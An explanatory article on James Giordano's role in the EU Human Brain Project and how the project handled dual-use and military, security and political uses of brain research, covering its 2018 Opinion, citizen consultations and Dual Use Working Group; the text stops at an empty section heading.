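# James Giordano and the dual use of brain science in the European Union's Human Brain Project

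## What was the Human Brain Project, and what part did James Giordano play in it?

The Human Brain Project (HBP) was a European research programme that built computing tools, data services and models for studying the brain. It ran from 1 October 2013 to 30 September 2023, according to Uppsala University's *Human Brain Project* page. The European Union contributed about €400 million and required the research to have civilian aims. The results could still interest armies, police forces and intelligence services, a problem known as dual use. James Giordano, an American scholar of neuroethics (the ethics of brain science), worked on this problem within the project in 2017 and 2018. During that time, he also wrote for the US military about uses of brain science.

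### Aims and size

The European Commission set up the HBP as one of its first two "Flagships", which were very large, long-running research projects. The other studied the material graphene. Inga Ulnicane, who worked inside the HBP for two years on its rules for dual use, counts more than 500 scientists and engineers at over 100 universities and institutes in some 20 countries in *The governance of dual-use research in the EU* (Ulnicane, 2020). The press often gave a higher cost than €400 million. Research Professional News, for example, called the HBP a €1-billion initiative. The figures differ because the EU's research programme covered only about 40 per cent of the planned cost, and the Commission expected industry and national governments to pay the rest.

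The Human Brain Project originally aimed to simulate the brain. The launch press release, Uppsala University's *Ethical challenges of human brain simulation*, described a plan to turn all existing knowledge of the human brain into models. Uppsala University's *The Human Brain Project* lists the six computing platforms planned for this work: brain simulation, high-performance computing, neuroinformatics (databases and software for brain research), medical informatics, neuromorphic computing (hardware that imitates neurons) and neurorobotics (robots that run on models of the brain). The promised results ranged from early diagnosis and simulated drug effects to a new kind of computer. By the final phase, the emphasis had moved to EBRAINS, a research infrastructure meant to outlast the project.

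The EU paid for the HBP from its information technology funding, and much of what the project built was general-purpose, so it was never purely medical.

### The civil-applications rule

After a start-up phase under an earlier EU programme, the HBP got its grants from Horizon 2020, the EU research programme that began in 2014. Article 19 of the Horizon 2020 regulation requires all funded research to have "an exclusive focus on civil applications".

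Applicants address the rule in an ethics checklist and a self-assessment, which become part of the grant proposal and then of the grant agreement. Their answers can then create binding obligations, and the Commission can follow them up with checks, reviews and audits.

The Commission's guidance for the self-assessment takes its definition of dual use from EU export-control law. It covers items that are normally used for civilian purposes but might have military applications or might help to spread weapons of mass destruction. This definition is easier to apply to an exported machine tool than to a brain atlas or modelling software that anyone can download.

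The guidance also allows military partners to take part in a project. Researchers may develop generic technologies, products or knowledge that meet both civilian and military needs, "provided that the research itself has a clear focus on civil applications". This wording is looser than that of the regulation, which requires an "exclusive" focus. The test applies to the aim of the research, not to who might want the results, so an HBP team could design a chip that a defence company later found useful, as long as the team's own purpose was civilian.

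Applicants must also say whether anyone could misuse their materials, methods or knowledge for unethical purposes. This requirement addresses the concern about brain science more directly, but researchers have to guess, before they start, at uses that may be many years away.

Dual use in EU research first became an issue in fields other than neuroscience. Ulnicane cites work by Jakob Edler and Andrew James, who found that the Commission recognised in the mid-1990s that half of the projects in its civilian programme had a strong dual-use dimension, especially in aeronautics, information technology and materials. More recently, the EU created a European Defence Fund, which openly pays for military research. A laboratory with both civilian and defence grants has to keep the two kinds of work apart, and Ulnicane asks how it could do so in practice.

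The United States, by contrast, funded its counterpart to the HBP, the BRAIN Initiative, partly through the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which set out to develop neurotechnology for military use. Neurotechnology means tools that measure or change brain activity, such as brain stimulation and brain–computer interfaces. An American adviser on military neuroscience who joined the HBP was therefore moving between two quite different systems.

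### What "dual use" means

The term "dual use" has two meanings, and people often shift between them. In the narrow sense, research is dual-use if it has both civilian and military applications. In the wider sense, it is dual-use if people can use it to help or to harm, whoever they are.

The two senses classify cases differently. An army hospital that treats head injuries with a new brain model is a military user, but most people would welcome its work. The narrow sense would not cover a police force that used brain scans to interrogate suspects, because the police are civilian users.

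Ulnicane, drawing on a history by Haico te Kulve and Wim Smit, describes how attitudes to the narrow sense have changed too. During the Cold War, officials saw dual use as a nuisance because a hostile country could buy military technology by passing off the order as civilian. After the Cold War, many came to see it as a selling point because one research budget could serve both defence and industry, though bioethicists still worried about it. The US government later introduced the label "dual-use research of concern" for life-science research open to malicious use, which shifted attention from military users to harmful ones.

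The HBP's own ethics researchers ended up dissatisfied with the two-way division behind "dual use". In the Human Brain Project's *Ethics and Society in Brain Research* (2023), a collection of essays on the project's ethics work, they report that the boundaries blur in practice because civil and military bodies may fund the same research, armies may use a technology for civilian purposes, and people disagree about what counts as misuse. They preferred to ask which political, security, intelligence and military (PSIM) uses would be harmful. This includes uses by the police and the intelligence services, which a simple division between civilian and military tends to leave out.

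### The Ethics and Society division

The people who did this work belonged to the HBP's Ethics and Society division, Subproject 12 (SP12). In a bibliography of the division's output, the Human Brain Project (2023) says the division's share of the budget was about 5 per cent and describes itself as the only large brain initiative to make social science and the humanities part of its core research from the start.

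Four institutions did most of the work. King's College London ran a Foresight Lab that studied where the research might lead. Uppsala University in Sweden handled neuroethics and philosophy under Kathinka Evers, a philosopher who also led the division. The Danish Board of Technology organised public consultations, and De Montfort University in Leicester helped manage ethical issues inside the project.

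Their shared method was Responsible Research and Innovation (RRI). Under RRI, researchers should think about the effects of their work on society while they can still change course. The HBP's plans followed one of several versions of RRI, the one that a British funding council uses, which has four steps: anticipate, reflect, engage and act. The Human Brain Project (2015) wrote these steps into its partnership agreement with the Commission.

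The work on dual use illustrates the steps fairly well. Anticipation means describing what a line of research might lead to, intended or not, and the King's group did this in a 2018 report on existing and expected uses of neurotechnology in the four PSIM areas. Reflection means that researchers examine their own purposes and assumptions. The ethics staff held laboratory workshops on this for the engineers of neuromorphic computers, in Heidelberg in November 2017 and in Manchester in June 2018. For engagement, the Danish Board consulted 241 residents of eight European countries in 2016. Action, the last step, means letting all this change the project. The division's main instrument for this was the Opinion, a document with recommendations on a single subject. The partnership agreement called for one set of opinions a year, but the project's bibliography lists three published Opinions over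 the decade, on data protection, dual use and artificial intelligence.

Article 19 already existed, but a team can meet every condition of its grant without ever discussing who else might use its results. *Experimentation, learning and dialogue* (Ulnicane, 2023), written with Tara Mahfoud of King's and Arleen Salles of Uppsala, presents RRI as a way to get beyond the dominance of legal compliance. RRI has a well-known weakness, which its supporters call the Collingridge dilemma: early on, nobody knows enough about a technology to regulate it well, and by the time they do, it is hard to change. Regular discussion during the research may soften that dilemma, but it does not remove it.

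The 2015 agreement did not include dual use among SP12's three overall objectives, which were privacy and data protection, the ethics of simulation, and disorders of the mind and brain. The Danish Board of Technology's *Workshop* (2016) notice records a half-day meeting on 11 November 2016, at which the division, the project's Ethics Advisory Board and its ethics rapporteurs discussed possible military and defence applications of HBP research. According to the notice, EU funding obliged the project to do non-military research, but armed forces might still take an interest in the results. In dated sources, Giordano's name first appears alongside the project's a few months after that meeting.

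### Giordano's post at Uppsala

During these years Giordano was a professor of neurology and biochemistry at Georgetown University Medical Center in Washington, where he headed the Neuroethics Studies Program. He had published on neuroscience in intelligence and defence since at least 2010 and held several US advisory posts.

The fullest description of his HBP role is a biography on LittleSis, a public database of influential people. It describes Giordano as a senior researcher and task leader in SP12, in the neuroethics and philosophy group at Uppsala's Centre for Research Ethics and Bioethics, and lists his subjects as dual-use applications of brain science and issues in the study of consciousness. The biography is undated and on a third-party site, so it would be weak evidence alone, but other sources support it. *Development and Employment of Neurocognitive Science in Intelligence Operations*,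 a white paper he wrote with Casebeer and colleagues for American defence readers, lists the same Uppsala group as his second affiliation, after Georgetown, and includes a disclaimer that the opinions in it do not necessarily reflect those of the HBP or the US Department of Defense. He also wrote with Evers on both subjects named in the biography.

Dual use was already a topic at Uppsala before Giordano became involved. In 2008, Evers had co-written an article on the moral duties of researchers in dual-use work, which Giordano and his co-authors cite in the white paper. Giordano added a long familiarity with the American defence side.

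It is less clear when Giordano joined the project. The earliest of his papers that the project counts as its own, "Monkey business?", came out on 11 February 2017, according to an earlier edition of the project's bibliography (Human Brain Project, 2021). That paper was presumably under way in 2016, so he may have joined that year, but no dated source shows it. In April 2017 NSI (2017), an American research company, announced a briefing on brain-based weapons and introduced Giordano as a speaker from Georgetown and the HBP. The white paper dates from late May 2017 or after, since it cites a web page accessed on 22 May. CORDIS's *Human Brain Project Specific Grant Agreement 1*, the EU's public record of the grant phase from April 2016 to March 2018, describes SP12's reports by work package and does not name the people who produced them.

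There is only indirect evidence of when Giordano's role ended. His book chapter with Evers appeared on 14 November 2018 and the division's Opinion on dual use on 21 December 2018, and the project credits nothing by him after that. *The Human Brain Project*, an early 2019 survey of the project's ethics work by Salles, Bjaalie and colleagues, has four authors from Uppsala, and Giordano is not among them. Uppsala's staff lists also omit him. Uppsala University's *Neuroethics & neurophilosophy* page, last changed in April 2023, names Georgetown's neuroethics group among its collaborators but does not list Giordano on the team. These absences are weak evidence, because the same page also omits Salles, who worked on the project at Uppsala for years. The HBP dissolved its subprojects when its last phase began in 2020, so nobody can have been a task leader in SP12 much beyond March of that year.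 Giordano can safely be described as active in the project in 2017 and 2018.

### Titles and the Working Group

The biographies differ on what he led. The LittleSis text describes him as a task leader within SP12. Georgetown University's *James Giordano* page says that he "previously served" as Task Leader of the "Project on Dual-Use Neurotechnologies" of the HBP, which sounds like something larger. The HBP was divided into subprojects, which contained work packages, which in turn contained tasks, so a task was a small unit. Both titles most likely refer to one task on dual use within the Uppsala group's share of the work.

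No available record names Giordano as a member of the HBP's Dual Use Working Group, a formal, project-wide group that the HBP's Directorate set up in December 2018. The Danish Board of Technology's *Responsible use of brain research and super computing technologies* describes the group as a consequence of the Opinion. Ulnicane was one of its co-chairs. NSI's notice of April 2017 mentions the "ongoing efforts of a Working Group" of the HBP on brain science that could be turned into weapons, but NSI cannot have meant this group, which did not yet exist. It may have meant the circle that met in November 2016, or the four Uppsala researchers, including Giordano, who were then preparing a report on dual use.

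### What he wrote and what he co-signed

That report, *Dual Use in Neuroscientific and Neurotechnological Research* (2017), is the closest thing to a product of Giordano's task. Evers, Michele Farisco, Giordano and Salles (in alphabetical order) wrote it. They start from the medical rule of doing no harm and observe that researchers cannot guarantee it once others apply their findings. They use "dual use" for applications that differ from the intended ones, or that someone specifically intends as a threat to health or the environment. This is much nearer to the wide sense of the term than to the export-control definition. A year later, Giordano and Evers published a book chapter under almost the same title, with Giordano as first author.

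The project's 2023 bibliography credits fifteen papers and chapters by Giordano and co-authors to the HBP, all from 2017 and 2018: the chapter with Evers, "Monkey business?", a chapter on neuroscience and national security, and articles on biological data risks, recovering consciousness, neuromodulation, electrical stimulation and creativity, psychopathy and moral judgement, psychiatric classification, recurrent violence, brain science and law, moral enhancement, ethical guidance for international biomedicine, head transplants, and low-dose radiation for Alzheimer's disease. Only two have a co-author from the Uppsala group, Evers in both cases. Several have no evident link to the HBP's research, so the list probably includes any publication that acknowledged the project and is a poor measure of what he did for it.

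The Human Brain Project's 2023 bibliography lists 17 authors for the Opinion of December 2018, including Giordano, from all four of the division's main institutions. The 2021 edition gives only the first seven names, followed by "et al.", and one of the seven is Farisco, who is missing from the 2023 list. If both lists are right about the people they name, the Opinion had at least 18 authors. The 2021 list stops after Tyr Fothergill, just before Giordano's name would appear, so the evidence for his co-authorship comes from the 2023 list alone.

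The 2021 edition also dates the Opinion to 8 March 2018, nine months too early. It dates all three Opinions to 8 March, each in a different year, and this looks like the day someone uploaded the files. Neither edition records who drafted which part, and the names are listed alphabetically, so their order doesn't show it either.

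## Which military and security uses of brain research caused concern?

The HBP's ethics researchers were concerned about uses including boosting soldiers' performance, surveillance, incapacitating drugs and weapon targeting. Many of their examples came from American military programmes. They thought that civilian results from projects like the HBP could contribute to similar work, even though the EU funded only research with civilian aims.

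### Brain tools outside the clinic

In *Dual Use in Neuroscientific and Neurotechnological Research*, Giordano and Evers (2018) treat medicine as the normal setting for the tools of brain science and call applications outside the clinic "dual use." They note that definitions vary and can include lifestyle and wellness products, as well as use by do-it-yourself "biohackers" and armed forces.

They attribute the wider interest to the growing ability of these tools to "access, assess and affect" cognition, emotion and behaviour. A scanner gives access to brain activity, software assesses what the activity means, and a drug or an electric current affects it. A psychiatrist might use all three to treat depression. An interrogator might want the same tools to find out whether a suspect is lying, and a commander might want them to keep a tired pilot alert.

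Giordano and Evers identify risks to public safety and public health. As in the Uppsala report of 2017, they accept that nobody can rule out harm, and they ask researchers to minimise it. Do-it-yourself users pose a particular problem because they work without the doctors, ethics committees or grant agreements that restrain laboratories. They also no longer need to build their own equipment. Mantellassi and Madziwa (2025), in *Neurotechnology in the Military Domain*, a primer for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), mention headbands sold by Muse and Emotiv that read brain waves and give the wearer feedback on focus or stress.

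The chapter defines dual use so broadly that it covers both a meditation headband and a military interrogation. A further test is needed to separate the harmful cases from the harmless ones, and the Opinion of December 2018 was an attempt to supply one. It opens with almost the same phrase as the chapter's definition, "access, assess and affect thought, emotion and behaviour". Giordano and Evers both signed the Opinion, so the shared wording doesn't show which of them contributed it.

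Giordano and two colleagues had already addressed the international side of the problem in February 2017, in his first paper for the project. Their example was China, where the Chinese Academy of Sciences was quickly building its capability and standing in brain research. The stated purpose was medical. Mu-ming Poo of the China Brain Science Project had told a neuroethics meeting that one in five Chinese people were likely to have a neurological disease in their lifetime. Giordano and his colleagues treated such research as potentially dual-use and as a source of international influence. On that view, the European rule could keep EU money out of military research, but it could not limit what other countries did with comparable knowledge or with results that the HBP published openly.

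### The Opinion's examples

In a list that Ulnicane quotes, the Opinion raises concerns about the "enhancement" of soldiers, intelligence gathering, image analysis, threat detection, manipulation of emotional states, incapacitation of adversaries, and autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons, including armed robots that use machine learning to find and destroy targets. The ethics division described the technologies behind these uses as "already in use or in advanced stages of development".

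To sharpen soldiers' thinking and keep them awake, armies had given them drugs used to treat schizophrenia and dementia, according to *The Limits of Dual Use*, a 2018 essay in *Issues in Science and Technology* by Tara Mahfoud, Christine Aicardi, Saheli Datta and Nikolas Rose of the Human Brain Project's Foresight Lab at King's College London. DARPA had also paid for systems that use a person's brain to analyze images and detect threats. The person looks at images or a landscape, and sensors on the head pick up the signal that the brain produces when it detects a target, sometimes without the person being aware of it. A computer then flags the image or gives a warning.

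Lie detection was less advanced. Two companies, Cephos and No Lie MRI, had developed it using brain scanners, but the evidence came from laboratory studies in which researchers told volunteers to lie or tell the truth. Mahfoud and colleagues point out that a real accusation affects the brain in unknown ways, and that guilty people are likely to use tricks to hide their lies.

Technology for manipulating emotions was mostly at the prototype stage. In January 2018, the University of Basel's *From Healthcare to Warfare* reported rapid growth in prototypes for modulating soldiers' emotions, cognition and behaviour. Nearly eight years later, Mantellassi and Madziwa still judged military neurotechnology to be "in its very early stages", with much of the research done in laboratories in a few countries. The Opinion's phrase about advanced development therefore made brain interfaces and brain stimulation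 sound closer to battlefield use than they were.

### How civilian results could reach harmful uses

The route from medicine to incapacitating agents is the best documented. Pharmacologists learn which chemicals act on pain or consciousness, and drug companies turn them into painkillers and anaesthetics. A security agency then looks for a version potent enough to work through the air, and police release it into a building. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, many such agents have ordinary medical uses or could help develop treatments for dementia. Releasing them into a building is dangerous because nobody can control how much each person inhales. When Russian forces ended a theatre siege in Moscow this way in 2002, many hostages died of fentanyl overdose.

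This use therefore predated the HBP, but its legality was unsettled. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows some toxic chemicals for law enforcement, including riot control. In 2015, 20 countries argued that this exception should not cover aerosols that act on the central nervous system, and the convention's member states adopted that position in December 2021. The HBP did not make drugs, but it initially planned to simulate their effects, which could in principle help someone look for a more potent agent.

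Research on prosthetic limbs could have another military use, the remote control of robots. Surgeons place an implant in the part of the brain that controls movement, where it records the activity of groups of neurons. Software learns which patterns go with which intended movements and sends commands to an artificial arm. Researchers tried this first in monkeys and then in paralysed people. If the signal is wireless, it can also control an arm that isn't attached to the patient, or another kind of machine. Mahfoud and colleagues suggested that one person with an implant could, "in theory at least", control several robots in distant places.

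By 2025, Mantellassi and Madziwa considered controlling uncrewed vehicles one of the most probable military uses of brain–computer interfaces, and reported expectations that operators would soon steer whole swarms with them. According to UNIDIR's *Innovations Dialogue 2025* (2026), military laboratories are exploring such direct links. A commander's use of an implant to change a soldier's emotions or decisions remains among the more speculative uses. Interfaces with built-in AI may cause a less dramatic loss of control sooner. Kamienski, in *When the Military Brain Merges with an AI-Neural Interface*, warns that they could weaken soldiers' autonomy and make their reasoning more like the algorithm's.

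The HBP's own computing work was a third possible route to military and security use. Maps of the brain give engineers ideas for neuromorphic chips and better algorithms. These might recognise faces in moving video, which the leading systems of 2018 handled much less well than still images. A police force could buy the software for surveillance, and a weapons manufacturer could adapt it to pick out targets. The HBP's engineers would have designed only the chips and algorithms, and different people would have taken each later step.

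That first step is also the least certain. Image recognition has improved enormously since 2018, but mostly through larger models and more computing power on conventional chips, with little help from brain maps. The surveillance and targeting uses are much closer now than they were then, though the HBP contributed little to this. The debate about military neurotechnology also tends to overlook brain-inspired computing. Mantellassi and Madziwa define neurotechnology as tools that monitor, interact with or alter the nervous system, which excludes chips that only imitate it. The Opinion covered both, which was sensible for a project that involved so much information technology.

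Robotics raised the same worry. *Ethical and Social Aspects of Neurorobotics* (Aicardi, Akintoye and colleagues, 2020) describes an HBP platform that connects a model of part of the brain to a simulated or physical robot. The robot acts, its sensors register what happened, and the model produces the next movement. A medical researcher can use this loop to study how faulty circuits cause the symptoms of Parkinson's disease. A robot maker could use it to help a machine move more smoothly and sense its surroundings better, and an arms company could put the result into an armed vehicle.

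In 2020 this was a distant prospect. The technology had "limited maturity", and robots in general still struggled to adapt to changing conditions. Armed forces have since made more use of AI and uncrewed systems, but that does not show that models of the brain contributed. However, the HBP designed its tools to be open and easy to customise, so it would have had little control over later users. According to Research Professional News, the Opinion found that open science makes it hard to manage the applications of brain research responsibly.

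### The case against the civilian–military divide

Mahfoud and colleagues argued for abandoning the civilian–military distinction, which has blurred as armies take part in domestic security. A rule about researchers' intentions, like the HBP's, cannot stop others from later putting harmless research to hostile use. Calling an application "misuse" also does not settle whether it is acceptable, because a government may defend it as necessary for national security.

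They propose looking instead for harmful political, security, intelligence and military (PSIM) uses. The old division between civilian and military uses most clearly misses the political ones. In a 2015 experiment, Roberta Sellaro and colleagues passed a weak current through the front of volunteers' brains while the volunteers sorted names from their own and another social group. The stimulation reduced unconscious bias against the other group. A government might want to shape attitudes to a minority in a less benign way, or to influence voters or protesters. Its ministries would be civilian users, so a ban on military applications would not affect them. The science is a long way from this, since researchers don't know exactly which brain regions such a current reaches.

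*Limits of Dual Use*, a reply in the same magazine, *Issues in Science and Technology*, accepts the concern but objects that the essay blurs the narrow and wide senses of "dual use". The wide sense arose only after 2001, by which time Australian researchers had accidentally created a highly lethal pox virus. The objection is fair, because the wide sense already covers harm done by a ministry.

The four areas are still useful as a list of places to look, but they do not show which uses within an area are harmful. They also overlap, since face recognition serves both intelligence and security, and they leave out the private biohackers whom Giordano and Evers had included. The Human Brain Project's later online tool, *Dual Use of Concern and Misuse*, partly fixes this omission by adding "other purposes" to the four.

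### What made research "of concern"

The Opinion adopted the American label "dual-use research of concern" but redefined it to cover neuroscience, new technology and brain-inspired computing "for use in the political, security, intelligence and military domains". Such work is of concern if someone could use it to harm citizens' health or well-being, or to put their safety, security or peace at risk. It is also of concern if researchers carry it out "without responsible regard to such potential uses".

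The definition works well for some cases. It includes an incapacitating gas for riot police, and it excludes a trial of brain stimulation for soldiers with post-traumatic stress if the researchers have considered other uses.

Most of the HBP's work is harder to classify. Read strictly, the definition excludes a neuromorphic chip designed for brain simulation, because the team did not design it "for use" by an army or the police. The Opinion would then miss much of the research it was meant to address. But if any possible use of the chip counts, nearly all computing research qualifies. The Opinion's definition has no thresholds like those of the US National Institutes of Health, which apply their own version of the label only if people can "reasonably" anticipate the misuse, the research lends itself to direct misapplication, and the threat is significant and has broad potential consequences.

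Oddly, the condition about responsible regard also means that if two laboratories built identical chips, only the one that never discussed the chips' uses would be doing research of concern. That makes sense if the aim is to change how laboratories behave, but it doesn't help a funder to judge the chip. It is unclear whose safety counts, because an image-analysis system may protect one country's citizens and help to kill another's.

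Specialists also disagree about whether intent matters. *Dual use in the 21st century* contrasts older definitions, which include accidental misuse, with reports for the Royal Society and the Dutch Research Council that single out intentional misuse. The Opinion's wording does not require bad intent, so a stimulation device that accidentally harmed its users could qualify.

The ethics division conceded in the Opinion that how to identify research of concern would remain a matter of debate. The definition gave researchers something to discuss, but it was not precise enough to determine which projects were of concern. Ulnicane reports that when HBP staff surveyed their colleagues, some took the question to be about civilian and military uses and predictably answered that they had no dual-use issues. Others thought misuse too remote to predict, or said that people can misuse anything.

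### What the public thought

The HBP also wanted to know what people outside research thought. The Danish Board of Technology's *Citizens consulted on how to deal with possible dual use* describes a consultation of 2,289 people in 12 countries. Of these, 2,048 answered an online survey between September and December 2017. The survey included texts and a video about the research and its dilemmas. The other 241 attended full-day workshops in eight countries in November 2017 and March 2018. They received information beforehand, and trained facilitators helped with their discussions. Both groups considered questions of principle and three examples of how others might apply research like the HBP's. The project's bibliography dates the workshop report to 2016, which must be a mistake.

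The Danish Board of Technology's accounts differ on the ten countries where it promoted the survey. One includes Malta, while *Citizen workshops* lists Poland instead. Only the list with Poland, together with the workshops in England and Malta, adds up to 12 countries.

Participants broadly supported brain research and wanted openness about its results. Their most common worries were surveillance, privacy and hacking, artificial intelligence, and social and political control. People in the workshops also feared a dehumanised society and a loss of free will. They supported further research provided that governments developed international laws and ethical guidelines, and suggested a body to monitor and enforce them. Most of these worries concern political and intelligence uses more than weapons, which fits the argument for considering more than military uses.

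However, the consultation is weak evidence of what Europeans generally think. The Board recruited online participants through publicity, so people who already cared about the subject were probably more likely to answer. The workshops had about 30 people per country, too few for national comparisons. The organisers also asked specifically about PSIM uses and supplied explanations and examples, so the answers show how people reacted to the HBP's account of the risks, not what they would have raised unprompted.

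As a partner in the Human Brain Project, the Danish Board of Technology also had an interest in how the public saw the project. It told researchers that future funding depended on public acceptance and that adopting rules on political, security, intelligence and military uses "could serve as self-preservation". The Board had promised in *We ask European citizens* that the results of its online survey would help to focus the workshops, but the first workshops took place while the survey was still running.

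## What did the project recommend, and what came of it?

In its December 2018 Opinion, the HBP's ethics division asked the project to look for harmful uses of its own research. It also asked the EU to look beyond researchers' stated intentions, and asked universities and industry to educate and regulate themselves. The HBP acted on most of the advice addressed to it, mainly through the Dual Use Working Group. The advice to the EU had little visible effect, and European policy has since moved towards funding dual-use research.

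### How the Opinion came about

While planning its work, the division had mapped the ethical and social issues that the HBP raised. There were too many to tackle at once, so it chose four or five after discussions across the project and with the Ethics Advisory Board. Data protection came first and dual use second. Ulnicane, Mahfoud and Salles write that work on the dual-use Opinion began in 2015, because the team thought the EU's civil-only rule was too limited to deal with concerns about brain research.

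Scoping reports, webinars and the citizen consultation followed. The division also invited outsiders who knew about weapons and security. The programme of one seminar, the Danish Board of Technology's *Dual use, future computing, neurorobotics and the Human Brain Project*, lists Edward You, an agent from the FBI's Weapons of Mass Destruction Directorate, and Jürgen Altmann of the Technical University of Dortmund, who was to speak on military interest in supercomputing, AI and robotics. One session was about managing research "to prevent dual use". The Opinion eventually set a more modest aim, "responsible dual use", the phrase used in its title.

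The ethics staff took the draft to people who were building the technology, in laboratory workshops in Heidelberg and Manchester. They picked laboratories whose work was more likely to raise concerns and kept each meeting to around 20 people. They worked closely with doctoral students and early-career researchers, who did most of the research. Participants received the draft beforehand and discussed invented scenarios at the workshops. The scientists had suggested making these scenarios resemble science fiction. Fictional cases let people talk about misuse without accusing their own project. The organisers based the stories on the laboratories' research and on real events so that they weren't too remote.

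The organisers also decided to keep the discussions confidential and out of any report or publication. However, the Human Brain Project (2023) lists a report on each workshop in its bibliography, and the summary of the Manchester report mentions sections on the general and scenario discussions. Perhaps the decision covered only who said what.

### The recommendations

Ulnicane, who helped develop the Opinion, gives the fullest account of its advice. The Opinion recommended that the HBP evaluate what its work might mean for dual-use research of concern, ensure responsible use of its data and services, consider conditions for working with institutions that receive military funding, and develop teaching on dual use.

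The advice on partners was the most awkward, because a ban on those with military money could have excluded much of European science. EU guidance allows military partners, and in a passage quoted by Research Professional News, the division noted "considerable interpenetration" in many universities between civilian research and research with security, military or intelligence funding. The Opinion recommended only that the project consider conditions for partners, and left the decision to the HBP's managers.

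The division wanted EU dual-use policy to cover what other people could do with research results, as well as what the researchers intended. It also wanted the EU to fund research on dual use and create an advisory body to oversee all EU-funded research with political, security, intelligence or military potential. Dual-use potential is so common in EU projects that the body would have needed a way to decide which ones to examine.

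The project gave softer advice to everyone else. It said neuroscientists should learn about the social and ethical side of their work, including dual use, and research institutions and companies should regulate themselves. Self-regulation is easy to recommend because it needs no new law, but it depends on companies being willing to turn down paying customers.

The Opinion places responsibility in "processes and practices within research and development systems" as well as in the conduct of individuals. A doctoral student who worries about the use of a new chip can do little if nobody in the laboratory has the time or the duty to listen. The division therefore proposed distinguishing responsible from irresponsible systems of research, and most of its recommendations concern institutions.

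### Giordano and Evers's recommendations

The chapter that Giordano and Evers published a few weeks earlier starts instead from the researcher's duty to minimise harm. In the abstract, they describe their recommendations only as "ethical guidance" for potentially dual-use research and mention no oversight body or conditions for partners, so the comparison with the Opinion is more about approach than individual proposals.

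According to both texts, the idea of dual use needs clarifying and good intentions are not enough. They differ more on whom the advice could reach. Giordano and Evers are concerned about do-it-yourself users, among others, whereas the Opinion addresses a research project, a funder, universities and industry, none of which has much authority over someone experimenting at home. The Opinion is more practical for a laboratory with an EU grant because it proposes who should act. Guidance about harm could in principle apply to anyone, but it does nothing to make a biohacker follow it.

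### The Dual Use Working Group

The HBP's Directorate gave the working group a mandate that defined its purpose, composition, activities and resources. The Danish Board of Technology led the effort to set up the group. The group was to evaluate research within the project and share the recommendations and its own experience with governments, the Commission and research associations.

The group included researchers, engineers and administrators from every part of the HBP. Most were ethics rapporteurs, members of the scientific teams who reported on ethical issues alongside their normal jobs. The group met online every two months, usually for about an hour with some 15 people. Ulnicane and her colleagues chose this "light" approach, as they call it, to avoid overloading the rapporteurs. They admit that it limited how deeply the group could discuss the issues.

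The main tool was a yearly self-assessment, which the HBP called a "one-pager", in which a rapporteur listed the ethical issues in one part of the project. The working group added dual use and misuse to the subjects covered and supplied a shared document of definitions and questions, which its members kept revising. Rapporteurs could survey their colleagues, raise the issues at a meeting or by email, or work mostly alone. They then discussed the one-pager with the leaders of their part of the project, the ethics staff and the Ethics Advisory Board.

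This arrangement put the questions to people who understood the research, but it also meant that teams largely assessed themselves. The published accounts mention no power to stop a piece of work, so the group's influence depended on persuasion.

### An invented self-assessment

"No military use" can be mistaken for "no concern". Suppose an HBP team is writing software that uses brain-wave recordings to estimate how alert a person is. Doctors want it for patients who cannot speak. The rapporteur emails a survey asking whether the work has any dual-use issues. Everyone on the team answers no, because their grant must have civilian aims, no army is involved, and the software doesn't yet work outside the laboratory. The rapporteur writes that there are no dual-use issues because the research is civilian and fundamental. Those reasons are true, and the entry would satisfy the civil-applications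 rule.

The rapporteur could instead ask who might want to know how alert another person is, and whom that could harm. An interrogator could save the important questions for when a detainee is most tired. A government could make lorry drivers wear a headset and give the recordings to the police. An army could use the software to decide when a drone crew needs rest. Only the drone crew is a military case, and it may well be the least harmful of the three. The Centre for Research Ethics & Bioethics at Uppsala also describes non-military harms on its blog, including monitoring populations and controlling their behaviour.

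The revised page would identify the concern as monitoring people who are not free to refuse. The team might promise to publish the software's error rates, require users of the trained model to accept an agreement, and return to the question once the software works on people it was not trained on. The research itself would not have changed, and nobody could say how likely the interrogation is. But the working group could discuss specific questions, including whether to release the model at all.

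### What the real self-assessments contained

Guerrero (2023), in *Overview of ethical issues across the HBP (OP9.9)*, compiled the rapporteurs' findings near the end of the project. Researchers working on learning, robotics and brain-inspired computing held that many of their tasks were "too fundamental to raise clear ethical challenges", because no application was feasible within the grant period. That period lasted only about three years, so their answer is little guide to how someone might use the work in ten years. Their rapporteur saw the difficulty and asked how to start the discussion early enough to be useful but late enough to have something to anticipate.

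According to the entry for the HBP's Medical Informatics Platform, which lets researchers analyse hospital data, the risk of misuse was minimal and responsibility lay with the users. The entry on neuromorphic computing services was more candid. According to it, such networks had no known use outside civilian applications, but there were "clear possibilities" for such use in future, and removing the risk entirely would probably mean closing the services to everyone. More than four years after the working group was formed, the quality of the answers still varied a lot.

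### Claimed results and obstacles

Ulnicane and her colleagues claim that the teams that took part in the laboratory workshops afterwards changed how they reported the possible implications of their work. They say participants recommended that laboratories discuss ethical worries every year and that universities teach responsible research to master's and doctoral students. They also say the working group became a place where people could raise a concern and find others to discuss it with. In the Human Brain Project's collection of essays, Ulnicane adds that another EU-funded project asked the group for training and advice.

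They also acknowledge obstacles. Many young researchers had little or no training in these matters, and some admitted they had never considered how anyone might misuse their work. Others did not want to predict the future. Some may have kept quiet because they feared for the future of their research. For many scientists, "ethics" meant getting approvals and filling in mandatory reports, so it was hard to persuade them to think about society more broadly. The workshops worked well but took so long to prepare that the staff could not repeat them in more than 100 laboratories.

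All three scholars worked on the HBP's dual-use activities, and Ulnicane co-chaired the group, so they were assessing work they had taken part in. They concede that success in changing research culture is hard to measure. They don't count the concerns raised or the research plans changed, and their strongest evidence is of a change in what some teams wrote down. Guerrero also worked for the HBP, but his overview includes less flattering details. Some researchers did not know that the project offered ethical support, and the ethics staff found that colleagues still tended to add social issues as an afterthought. The staff also worried that people would see their dual-use work as "ethics washing", or ethics done for show.

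There seems to be no independent evaluation of what the working group achieved, and the outside praise came before it had done much. In *From Healthcare to Warfare and Reverse* (2018), Ienca, Jotterand and Elger proposed a "neurosecurity framework" of regulation, ethical guidelines and awareness-raising. They called an HBP webinar "a first promising step" towards raising awareness, but they published before the Opinion appeared and before the working group existed. Ulnicane and her colleagues also cite recognition from an OECD working paper and a report for the US National Institutes of Health, both from 2019, when the group had barely started. The reply in *Issues in Science and Technology* disputes the HBP team's concept of dual use but does not evaluate the team's work inside the project.

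### Which recommendations the HBP carried out

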